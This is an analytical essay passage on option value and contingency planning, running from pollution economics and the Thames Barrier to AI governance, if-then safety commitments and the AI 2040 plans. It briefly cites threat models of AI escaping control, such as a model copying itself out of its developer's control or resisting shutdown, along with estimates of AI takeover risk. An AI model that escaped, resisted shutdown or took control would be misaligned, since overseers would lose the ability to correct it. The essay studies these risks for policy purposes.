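The same reasoning applies to a risky technology. Suppose a new technology would bring a gain of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. A country that adopts it cannot withdraw it. Waiting a year would reduce the gain to 90. The expected values are:

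- Go ahead now: 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45
- Wait, and find out for certain whether it is dangerous: 0.95 × 90 = 85.5
- Wait, find out nothing and go ahead anyway: 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 35.5

If L is the chance of learning the answer within the year, waiting is worth 35.5 + 50L, which is more than 45 if L is above 19%. Waiting may also cause harm, for example if people die of a disease that the technology would have cured. If that adds an expected loss of 10, L has to be above 39% for waiting to still be worth more than 45.

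Research seldom gives a certain answer. Suppose a year of tests would detect a dangerous technology 80% of the time but would also raise a false alarm about 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that the government abandons the technology after any alarm. Waiting is then worth about 67, which is still better than going ahead. If the tests detected a dangerous technology only 30% of the time, waiting would be worth about 42, less than going ahead, so the government should go ahead now.

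The 19% threshold also depends on the 5% chance of danger, which may be little more than a guess. If the chance of danger is 2%, waiting is better than going ahead now only if L is above 49%, and if it is 1%, L has to be above 99%. If it is 20%, going ahead now has an expected value of −120, so the government should not do it. Waiting is then worth 72L, which is better than rejecting the technology for good if there is any chance of learning. Two ministers who put the danger at 1% and 20% will therefore disagree about waiting, even if they agree about what a year of research could reveal.

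Few steps are completely irreversible. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree. If the country could withdraw a dangerous technology in time to avoid half the loss, going ahead now would be worth 70 instead of 45, and the threshold for waiting would rise from 19% to 38%.

Waiting does not by itself produce new knowledge. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. An official who proposes to wait should therefore be able to say who will study the danger in the meantime and what they might find. Sometimes people learn only by going ahead. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes a climate model in which people learn more about the damage from emissions when emissions are higher, so the prospect of learning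 can favour emitting more now. A small trial may be better than either waiting or full adoption if a failure in the trial would not spread.

### Precautions can be irreversible too

Precautions can be irreversible too, though restraint looks safe in the wilderness example, where only building is irreversible. A power company that installs expensive equipment to clean its smoke cannot get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Kolstad (1996) argues in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* that a society that expects to learn more may want to emit less now, to avoid lasting damage, or to invest less in pollution control, to avoid wasting money.

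Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, worked out an example with both kinds of irreversibility. A policy costing $2 billion would end annual emissions of 300,000 tons of a long-lasting pollutant. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the annual damage per ton will become either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and stay there. By an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, adopting the policy now is worth $500 million more than never adopting it. But the government could also wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage rises to $30. The table compares acting now with waiting.

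| Assumptions | Better course | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Wait | $87 million |
| The pollutant disappears half as fast | Act now | $162 million |
| The government can recover 90% of the policy's cost | Act now | $98 million |
| Damage will turn out to be $0 or $40 | Wait | $506 million |

The case for acting now is stronger in the second row, where the pollution is harder to reverse, and in the third, where the policy is easier to reverse.

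In the last row, surprisingly, greater uncertainty about the damage makes waiting more attractive. The government will want the policy if the damage turns out to be high, whether or not it acted early, but if the damage is zero, acting early will have wasted money. Widening the range while keeping the average at $20 makes that waste worse. However, Pindyck assumed that damage rises in proportion to pollution, so ten more years of emissions could not set off a catastrophe in his model.

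The possibility of a catastrophe may change whether it is better to act now or wait. In his 2006 review, Pindyck found that climate studies that left out catastrophes tended to favour moving slowly. In some of these studies, the sunk cost of precautions mattered far more than the long life of greenhouse gases, because warming was slow enough that countries could cut emissions later. Studies that included a catastrophe could favour early action, but only if emissions strongly affected its probability. In one model, a catastrophe with a fixed annual chance was a reason to pollute more, because polluting less did not reduce the risk. In another, the catastrophe happened once pollution passed an unknown threshold, and the best policy was very cautious. Pindyck concluded that the research did not show whether to act quickly or slowly on climate change, partly because the modellers had mostly assumed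 their catastrophes instead of inferring them from evidence.

### When the prospect of learning favours less caution

Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that expecting better information never strengthens the case for an irreversible step when the choice is all or nothing, but when people choose how much to do, it can be a reason to do either more or less now.

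Suppose a government can stop pollution now for 10 or in a year for 12, and there is a 20% chance that the pollution would do harm worth 100. If the government will learn nothing during the year, it should act now, because 10 is less than the expected harm of 20. If it will find out during the year whether the pollution is harmful, it can wait and pay the 12 only if necessary, at an average cost of 2.4. In this case, the prospect of learning is a reason to do less now. But if half the harm would be unavoidable after a year, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.2 × (12 + 50), or 12.4. That is more than the 10 it costs to act now, so the government should not wait.

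Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, called the two strategies "learn then act" and "act then learn". They studied a product whose damage builds up with use, and asked when the prospect of better science justifies using less of the product now. They found that people's "prudence", which measures how much more they save when their future becomes riskier, must be more than twice their aversion to risk. With the standard formula for the value of consumption that Weitzman used, prudence is (η + 1)/C and risk aversion is η/C, so the condition holds only if η is below 1, well under the usual values of 2 to 5. In this model, the prospect of learning is usually a reason for less precaution today, though the danger itself may still justify a great deal of it.

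Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) replied in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a case that fails one of them may still favour keeping options open. They thought the real exceptions were special and probably unimportant in practice. Even if they are right, an official who defends a precaution by saying that she expects to learn more also has to show that waiting would make action too late or much more expensive.

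### Preparing to regulate AI

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should build the capacity to oversee AI now, but leave restrictive rules until they are clearly needed. They assume that there is a real possibility of AI transforming society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, that nobody can predict its risks and benefits well, and that governments will eventually have to oversee it but need years to build the capacity to do so. Under their proposal, companies would report on their most advanced systems, officials would test those systems, and the law would protect employees who warn of dangers. Governments would also hire more experts and set security standards to help protect companies' systems from theft.

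Arrow and Fisher studied a different kind of waiting. In their example, nobody builds on the land while society learns about its value. Under Winter and Bullock's plan, companies continue to develop AI while the government delays rules until it learns more. Someone could instead argue that slowing or halting AI development preserves option value, since it may be impossible to withdraw a dangerous system after its release.

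Winter and Bullock can answer that rules are hard to reverse too. Their example is a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its underlying system. Had the bill become law, changing the threshold would have required a new law. They apply the same argument to deregulation. They opposed a 2025 proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for up to ten years, because Congress would have been unlikely to reverse it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

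### Whether preparation is nearly free

Winter and Bullock say their plan would have a "negligible" effect on innovation. This is plausible for most of the reporting. Under one proposed American rule, they estimate, about five companies would each have had to send the government an email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. (Gathering the information would take longer than sending the email, but companies that already test their systems would have much of it.)

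Some of their other measures would have greater drawbacks. They acknowledge that audits are a heavier burden, that publishing trade secrets would harm innovation, and that badly drafted whistleblower protections could help employees take secrets with them. They also want regulators to be able to update the definition of an advanced model, which makes it harder for a company to know whether the rules will apply to it. They suggest that California's legislators probably added the fixed $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups.

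That reassurance may have been valuable. Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, points out that investors who cannot recover their money are especially sensitive to risk, so stable and credible policy may encourage them more than tax incentives do. A company deciding whether to build a data centre has its own reason to wait if it cannot tell what regulators will do. Leaving the rules open gives the government flexibility, but the company bears part of the cost. But companies already face the risk that an unprepared government will regulate badly in a panic, and a competent regulator might reduce that risk. Winter and Bullock do not estimate either effect, so although they have a good case that reporting and hiring are cheap, their case that the whole plan is cheap is weaker.

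### Whether almost any spending is justified

They also want governments to treat the budget for keeping options open as "almost unlimited", in effort and political capital as well as money. They say that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being a waste, a 5% chance of some positive effect on such an important technology would justify the measure a thousand times over.

The argument leaves out the size of the effect. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of working, and an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. To break even, the programme must reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points if it works. If it reduces the chance by only 0.001 points, the expected benefit is $50 million, a twentieth of the programme's cost. To be worth a thousand times its cost, it would have to reduce the chance by 20 points.

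The value of information is also limited. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that for an all-or-nothing choice, option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the risky technology example, an immediate and certain answer would raise the expected value from 45 to 95, so the government should give up at most 50 to get it. The limit may be enormous for AI, but each new inspector or test provides only part of the answer. Political capital is limited too, so using it on AI leaves less for pandemics.

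The more modest claim that governments should spend several times as much as they do now, though not an almost unlimited amount, may still be right. The first experts a government hires probably teach it much more than the last. Winter and Bullock report that Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they think even Britain spends far too little.

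### Whether the evidence will come too late

Winter and Bullock warn that if governments start building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable, they will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Supporters of strict rules can make the same argument about legislation. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If a danger doubles every four months and a law takes a year to pass, the danger will be eight times as large when the law passes.

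An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose strict rules now would cost 30 in lost benefits and would certainly prevent a disaster that would cost 1,000. Preparation costs 2. If the technology is dangerous, there is a chance s that a prepared government will notice and impose the same rules in time, at a cost of 30. If p is the chance that the technology is dangerous, preparing has an expected loss of

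2 + p × [30s + 1,000(1 − s)]

| Chance of danger | Loss if the government does nothing | Loss with strict rules now | Preparing beats strict rules if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 0% |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 45% |
| 20% | 200 | 30 | 89% |

If the chance of danger is 5%, preparing is better than doing nothing even when the government has only about a 4% chance of noticing the danger and acting in time. This supports building capacity now. Leaving strict rules for later requires much more confidence that the government will notice and act in time. If it has a 70% chance of noticing the danger and then a 60% chance of acting in time, its overall chance of success is 42%, and adopting strict rules now is still slightly better than waiting.

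Winter and Bullock would dispute the assumption that strict rules work, because they expect research to continue in authoritarian countries if democracies restrict it. If strict rules prevented only half of disasters, the expected loss under them at a 5% chance of danger would be 30 + 25 = 55, worse than doing nothing. The comparison therefore depends on how other countries respond as well as on how quickly evidence arrives.

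Winter and Bullock's plan is weakest at the step from noticing a danger to stopping it. They mention Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and say that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. An employee could warn the government about such a release under the protections they propose, but officials might have no power to prevent it. Winter and Bullock deliberately left out a large expansion of emergency powers because a government could abuse them. That concern is serious, but leaving these powers out makes officials less likely to be able to stop a danger they have noticed. Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, which could give officials a limited power in advance.

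Governments that prefer strict rules now would still need most of the same staff and information to tell whether companies are obeying the rules and when it is safe to relax them.

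## Writing contingency plans and judging whether they would work

A government that postpones strict limits is relying on its officials to notice the danger later and act in time. A contingency plan sets out in advance how they will do so. The operators of the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, follow such a plan whenever a storm threatens to push the North Sea into the city. It has six parts:

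- What they watch: tide and storm forecasts.
- The trigger: a forecast that water will come over the river walls upstream of the barrier.
- The action: closing the gates.
- Who may order it: the controller on duty, who does not have to ask a minister.
- How long it takes: staff have to shut the gates hours before the surge arrives, so the controller must act on a forecast.
- How they rehearse it: staff test the gates every month.

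If planners leave out one of these parts, someone has to improvise it during the emergency. People also have to be able to check whether the trigger has been met. "When the flood risk becomes unacceptable" would be a poor trigger, because officials could still be arguing about whether the risk was unacceptable while the water rose.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

A new sea barrier takes decades to build, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a method for planning for such slow changes in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways* (2013), using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as their example. For each measure, planners work out the conditions under which it would no longer be good enough. They then list the measures that could replace it and draw the possible sequences like lines on an underground map. People can agree that a wall will be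 too low once the sea has risen 50 cm, even if some expect that in 2050 and others in 2100.

The trigger has to come before that point because raising the wall takes time. Suppose it takes 15 years. If the sea rises 3.6 mm a year, it will rise 5.4 cm during the work, so the town should start when the sea has risen 44.6 cm. If it rises 10 mm a year, the town should start at 35 cm. If the town waited for 44.6 cm and the sea then rose 10 mm a year, the wall would be too low for almost ten years.

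London's plan for its tidal defences, Thames Estuary 2100, works in much the same way. It covers 330 km of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates. The table gives the main deadlines from the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*.

| Deadline | What the agency expects by then | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Walls downstream of the barrier no longer give the required protection against storms | Raise some of them by 30 to 60 cm |
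| 2050 | Some walls upstream are too low for regular high tides | Raise them by about 50 cm |
| 2070 | The existing barrier no longer gives the required protection against storms | Have an improved or new system working |
| 2120 | Raising the upstream walls yet again would change the riverside too much | Have a barrier with locks and a second set of gates working |

If climate projections change, the agency will change the dates in its plan but not the heights. It has seven options for 2070, including upgrading the barrier, storing floodwater on marshes and building a new barrier further downstream. It intends to choose by 2040 because design, approval and construction take so long. Keeping every option open until then requires rights to the land for each one, in an estuary where land is in great demand.

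The Environment Agency monitors the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first ten-year review found that the sea had risen by an average of 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018, compared with 1.43 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the resulting changes. The agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the 2070 option from 2050 to 2040. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream work from 5 years to between 10 and 15. In 2012 it had favoured two of the options for 2070, but the review found little difference between the costs and benefits of several, so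 the agency kept them all open.

The timetable may still be too slow. According to Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, officials told ministers in August 2026 that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because the gates were closing more often than expected. IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* gives the expected cost as at least £20 billion. The agency's timetable allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, so a replacement for 2060 would require a decision by 2030, and one for 2050 would have required a decision in 2020. Thirty years does not look like an overestimate, since the hydrologist Hannah Cloke, quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, noted that it took 31 years to build the existing barrier after the flood of 1953.

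Frequent closures are a problem as well as the rising sea, because they can leave too little time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. The agency has been using the barrier against river floods as well as storm tides, and warned in its *West London Communities Information Page* (2023) that the barrier could not continue to do this and still do its original job reliably. The agency plans to stop closing the gates for smaller river floods, which will increase the risk in parts of west London. It could also reconsider a barrier with a second set of gates, which it currently thinks too expensive for 2070. According to the London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), the extra gates would act as a back-up and let operators close the barrier as often as they needed.

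Regular reviews showed that the walls and the decision needed earlier dates, and they did so decades before the old dates would have caused a flood. But sea level is unusually easy to monitor because it rises slowly and anyone can measure it. Reviewing a plan every five years would be far too slow for a danger that doubles every four months.

### What the warning is worth

The government in the running example can also prepare. It would carry on, watch for signs of the extreme scenario and switch to strict limits if they appeared. Suppose keeping the plan ready costs 1 in every scenario. In 5% of mild cases, a false alarm leads to the switch and brings the strict-limits loss of 30. In the extreme scenario, catching the warning reduces the loss from 100 to 60. (Strict limits from the start would have reduced it to 45, but some of the harm happens before the warning.) The severe scenario gives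 no warning. If officials catch 80% of real warnings, the average losses are:

- Mild: 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.5
- Severe: 1 + 40 = 41
- Extreme: 1 + 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 69

The expected loss is therefore

2.5 × (0.9 − q) + 41 × 0.1 + 69q = 6.35 + 66.5q

The table compares this with the other three options, whose expected losses are still 4 + 100q, 11 + 60q and 30.5 + 15q.

| Warnings caught | Expected loss with the plan | Values of q at which the plan is best |
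|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.35 + 66.5q | 7% to about 47% |
| 50% | 6.35 + 78.5q | 11% to 25% |
| 30% | 6.35 + 86.5q | 17.4% to 17.5% |

Nearly all the plan's value comes from the warning. The plan is the best option over a wide range when the warning is good, and partial limits are then never best. If the warning is poor, the plan is almost never best, even though the government has the same strict limits ready.

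A good warning also makes it easier for the two ministers to compromise. The minister who puts q at 1% would still rather carry on without a plan, but by her figures the plan adds only 2 to the expected loss, while partial limits add 6.6. The minister who puts q at 20% expects the plan to lose 3.35 less than partial limits, so he would gladly accept it.

To catch a warning in time, officials have to notice the signs, ministers have to decide to act, and inspectors have to impose the limits. For an overall chance of 80%, each step needs to succeed about 93% of the time. If each succeeds 67% of the time, the overall chance is 30%, and perfect sensors, which would make the first step certain, would raise it only to about 45%.

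The government could also make the trigger more sensitive. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 95% of real warnings but cause false alarms in 20% of mild cases. The expected loss would be 10.4 + 56q, which is lower than with the original trigger only if q is above about 39%. The better threshold therefore depends on q, which nobody knows, but officials need only judge whether it is above or below about 39%.

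### Whether anyone would give the order

When the alarm goes off, the person in charge has to decide whether to believe it. If q is 1%, the original trigger produces a real warning 0.8% of the time and a false one about 4.5% of the time, so only 15% of alarms are real. If q is 20%, about 82% are real. Switching to strict limits saves 40 if the alarm is real and wastes 30 if it is false, so switching is worthwhile only if the alarm has more than a 43% chance of being real, which requires q to be at least 4%.

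A minister who puts q at 1% would therefore ignore the warning, and by her own figures she would be right. If she is in office when it comes, the government will have paid for a plan it does not use. Anyone who estimates that 80% of warnings will lead to action has to consider who will be in power when one comes.

One solution is to take the decision away from ministers. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes rules that would automatically trigger stricter controls or suspensions when certain capabilities or incidents appeared. A minister who lost her nerve could not delay the response, but she also could not stop it if the alarm were obviously false. A short automatic halt while staff check the evidence would do less harm if the alarm proved false, provided the rules state who can end the halt and on what grounds.

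Other people may also expect a government not to carry out its threat. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that does not want anyone to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams to protect houses there. People expect it to build the dams anyway once there are enough houses, so they move in. The threat would work only if they believed it. Similarly, a government may threaten to shut down a dangerous technology, then find that hospitals and banks have come to depend on it. If a treaty on AI relied on sanctions, people would likewise doubt that the sanctions would be imposed.

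A government can make a threat more believable by making it less damaging to carry out. For example, it could require hospitals to practise working without the technology, so that a shutdown would disrupt them less. The government would also learn from these exercises whether a shutdown was possible.

### Britain's influenza plan

When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, Britain's pandemic plan was designed for influenza. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that influenza topped the country's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020. The officials who prepared for it did not expect a virus that people without symptoms would spread so widely.

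When the government wrote its pandemic strategy in 2011, it assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. It planned mainly for coping with the sick and the dead, and gave little thought to large-scale contact tracing or to what a lockdown would involve. In its July 2024 report on preparedness, the official Covid-19 inquiry concluded that the strategy was out of date and too inflexible, and that the government more or less abandoned it once the pandemic arrived.

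In 2016 British officials held a large exercise called Cygnus, based on a severe influenza pandemic, which showed that the country could not cope with one. By June 2020 they had completed only eight of its 22 recommendations. A smaller exercise in 2016, Alice, involved a coronavirus and showed the need for plans for quarantine and contact tracing. A rehearsal is useful only if someone has the money and authority to fix the problems it reveals, and in the following years the government reassigned many of its emergency planners to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

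Planning for influenza was reasonable, because it was a likely danger and some of the preparations, such as draft emergency legislation, were useful against Covid. The mistake was to prepare in detail for one scenario without stress-testing the plan to see how it would perform if the disease behaved differently. An official review by the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2023 recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. The inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and the government held one, called Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

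### Plans that mainly reassure

Some plans could not have worked even against the disaster they were written for. The sociologist Lee Clarke called these "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). One of his cases was the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska, where the pipeline company had promised to reach a spill within about five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service and took more than twelve hours to arrive. Nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill that size in open water, so the plan would have been unrealistic even if the barge had arrived on time.

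Clarke also studied American plans to move city dwellers to the countryside before a nuclear war. Officials based these plans on their experience of hurricane evacuations, treating a nuclear attack like a larger storm. He argued that organisations write such plans when they need to convince the public, regulators and themselves that they can control something they cannot. The planners need not be lying, since they may be good at handling small accidents and assume that the same methods will work on a huge one.

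This suggests some questions to ask of any plan. Has anyone carried out the action before, on anything like the same scale? Do the equipment and staff exist, and can an inspector count them? Could a rehearsal fail, and has one ever failed? Cygnus passes this last test, because its organisers reported that the country was not ready. If every exercise succeeds, the organisers have probably made them too easy.

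A fantasy document can be worse than having no plan, because people take risks they would otherwise avoid. Regulators might not have let so many tankers through the sound if they had known how little anyone could do about a large spill. A plan that works can have the same effect. In the running example, if q is 10% and 80% of warnings are caught, the plan has an expected loss of 13, compared with 14 for carrying on without it. But if the plan makes companies feel safer and they take enough extra risk to push q above 11.5%, the government would have been better off without it. The government can guard against this by making companies pay for the damage they cause, or by keeping the limits on risky activity that it would have wanted anyway.

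### If-then commitments by AI companies

Several AI companies have written contingency plans for their own products. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the idea, which companies had already begun to adopt. A developer states that if its AI system has a certain dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, it will have certain safeguards in place, and that it will delay the system if they are not ready. People who expect such abilities next year and people who doubt they will ever appear can agree to the same commitment, just as London's planners can agree on the height of a wall without agreeing on a date.

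Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had one of the more complete plans on paper. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025), the plan named an officer and the company's board as responsible for oversight, and required exercises in responding to incidents. Its trigger was also cautious. *All the labs' AI safety plans* explains that Anthropic treated a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which it released with stronger safeguards. Such a rule catches more real dangers but also causes more false alarms, and it shifts the burden of proof to the company that wants to release the model.

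Companies wrote these commitments voluntarily and can rewrite them. Mengesha (2026) pointed out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. In February 2026 the company published a new version that, according to Mengesha and colleagues, makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking verifiable measures. A reasonable argument for this condition is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the world may be no safer and the careful company will have less influence. But if every company adopted the condition, none would have to slow down first.

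OpenAI and Anthropic said in July 2026 that they had paused development over safety concerns and resumed after adding safeguards (Axios, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, 2026). This is the companies' own account, and they also decided when the new safeguards were good enough. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the American government to support an international system for slowing development, because slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

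It can also be hard to tell whether a company has reached a trigger. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a developer has crossed one. London's planners can settle a dispute about sea level by checking a tide gauge, but AI companies do much of the testing of their own models, and rivals or regulators may not accept the results.

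Mengesha describes other weaknesses. People stop trusting a trigger that gives too many false alarms and press for looser standards, while one that gives too few alarms lets harm build up unnoticed. Continuous monitoring is expensive, and without steady funding it tends to shrink to an occasional check. Uncertainty about thresholds also discourages cooperation. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, players together had to contribute enough money to prevent a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to succeed.

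Mengesha proposes a public registry to deal with some of these problems. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control. AI developers, cloud providers and government agencies would then file plans stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Companies might have to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their triggers were met. That would make it expensive to abandon a plan, but someone would still have to rule on whether a trigger had been met. Companies might also file vague triggers to avoid losing their bonds, so the authority would need the power to reject triggers that were too vague.

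Xavier reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment, found limited evidence of how well company safety frameworks work in practice. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* cites a report by the organisation Guidelight AI Standards, which found that few leading developers had published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control. Some may have unpublished plans, and there can be good security reasons for keeping details secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether those developers have a plan at all.

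### What governments would need in an AI crisis

A company's trigger normally prompts only that company to act. If a dangerous model had already spread to computers its developer did not control, a government would have to find it and order other firms to shut it down. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot study of what governments should be able to do in such cases.

They began with four groups of scenarios: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the most familiar dangers, they varied three features within each group, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, and looked for a scenario to match each combination. A lack of variety had skewed American planning in the 2000s. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, so the list of capabilities planners drew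 from them was skewed towards terrorism too.

The team then listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in public use, and managed to rate 13 of them. For each scenario, they asked whether the capability would apply, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. They ranked the capabilities under five rules. One rule counted the scenarios in which a capability would help without doing serious harm, and another counted only those in which it would stop the crisis outright.

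Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries close to the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this holds up, a government could begin preparing before deciding how cautious to be. The exception was the rule that counted only decisive measures, under which mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, more than any other capability.

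The agreement means less than it seems to because the rules overlap. Four of the five accept any capability that scores at least 2 for effectiveness, so they are bound to favour many of the same ones. The ranking changed substantially under the only rule that required a 3. A government that follows the majority of the rules could therefore become very good at convening meetings without being able to switch anything off.

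All but one of the 13 capabilities would usually need advance preparation. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were necessary and had no substitute. If a government had a 95% chance of carrying out each of the 12 independently, its chance of carrying out all of them would be only 54%. Preparing most of the capabilities may therefore achieve very little in these scenarios, so it is important to find the weakest ones.

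The researchers treat their results as tentative. Each capability had at most two ratings, all from the team itself, and a full study would need thousands of judgements. They gave every scenario equal weight, so a different set of scenarios could change the rankings. They also deliberately left out triggers, so the study can tell a government what to prepare but not when to use it. Their most practical advice is to name a lead agency for each type of crisis and check its contacts with AI companies and allied governments, which takes little enough effort to be worth doing without better data.

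Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have also been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They think a large cyberattack is most likely, perhaps one that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its exercises covered a range of scenarios that it did not treat as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

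Curi says the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws passed after the attack. This will not restore electricity, and the companies have an obvious interest in the content of those laws. Still, a disaster may make it possible to pass laws that have no chance today, and Congress would probably do better with a bill that its own staff and independent experts had already examined than with one written in the week after the attack.

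## Comparing the competing plans for superintelligent AI

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. The plan's announcement is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". The group became well known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a story in which a race to build superintelligence ends either in human extinction or in a few people taking permanent control. *AI 2040* is also a year-by-year story, but it describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects to happen. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

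### The five plans

In the story, an American president has to choose a policy in 2029, when companies are close to automating AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, described the choices in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded the same month, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Under Plan D, which the authors think is the most likely course, companies race each other and China at almost full speed and spend little on safety. Under Plan C, America uses part of its lead over China to work on safety, but slows down by only a few months so that China does not overtake it. Under Plan B, America also sabotages Chinese AI projects, which could give it more time but might start a war. Under Plan S, short for "shut it all down", countries agree to stop creating more capable AI systems, though people can keep using the existing ones.

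Plan A is a slowdown that the United States and China can each verify. Each country declares where its AI chips are and lets the other inspect its data centres. In the story, they pause all training of new systems in 2029 while they set up the inspections. They then let AI improve gradually until 2035, when it matches top human experts, and pause again until researchers know how to make more capable systems safe. Companies have to publish their research, which lets outsiders spot dangerous work and firms in other countries catch up. Even with these limits, the economy grows by about 50% in 2032.

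Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared the plans in a supplement. In *What Is AI 2040?*, Hamamoto (2026) reports Lifland's estimates. Lifland assumed that America attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the authors.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Risk of an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
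|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C with domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: one company slows down | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

The supplement has no estimates for Plan S. The chance of a great future is well below the chance of avoiding a takeover because people could still use obedient AI systems to fight a war or make themselves dictators.

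### Judgements, not measurements

These percentages are opinions, since nobody has built a superintelligence and there are no past cases to count. Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in his precise figures. Kokotajlo gave different figures in his interview. He put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%, and the chance of total catastrophe even then at about 15%, which he compared to Russian roulette with everyone. That 15% is about half of Lifland's 28% for an AI takeover alone, even though a total catastrophe should include a takeover.

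The authors disagree even more about the other plans. Their estimates of the risk of a takeover under Plan D range from 45% to 90%. Under Plan C, Kokotajlo and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, put the risk at roughly 70%, while co-author Ryan Greenblatt put it at about 20%.

Greenblatt (2025) had already published a similar list in October 2025. He estimated the risk of a takeover at 7% under his Plan A, which involved strong international cooperation and about ten years of work on safety, and at 75% under his Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort. His letters do not match those in *AI 2040* exactly. His Plan B, for example, is one to three years of extra time secured by the American government. Even so, his 7% is well below the estimates for Plan A in *AI 2040*, which its authors individually later put at 19% to 30%. He may have become more worried, or he may have had a better-run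 slowdown in mind.

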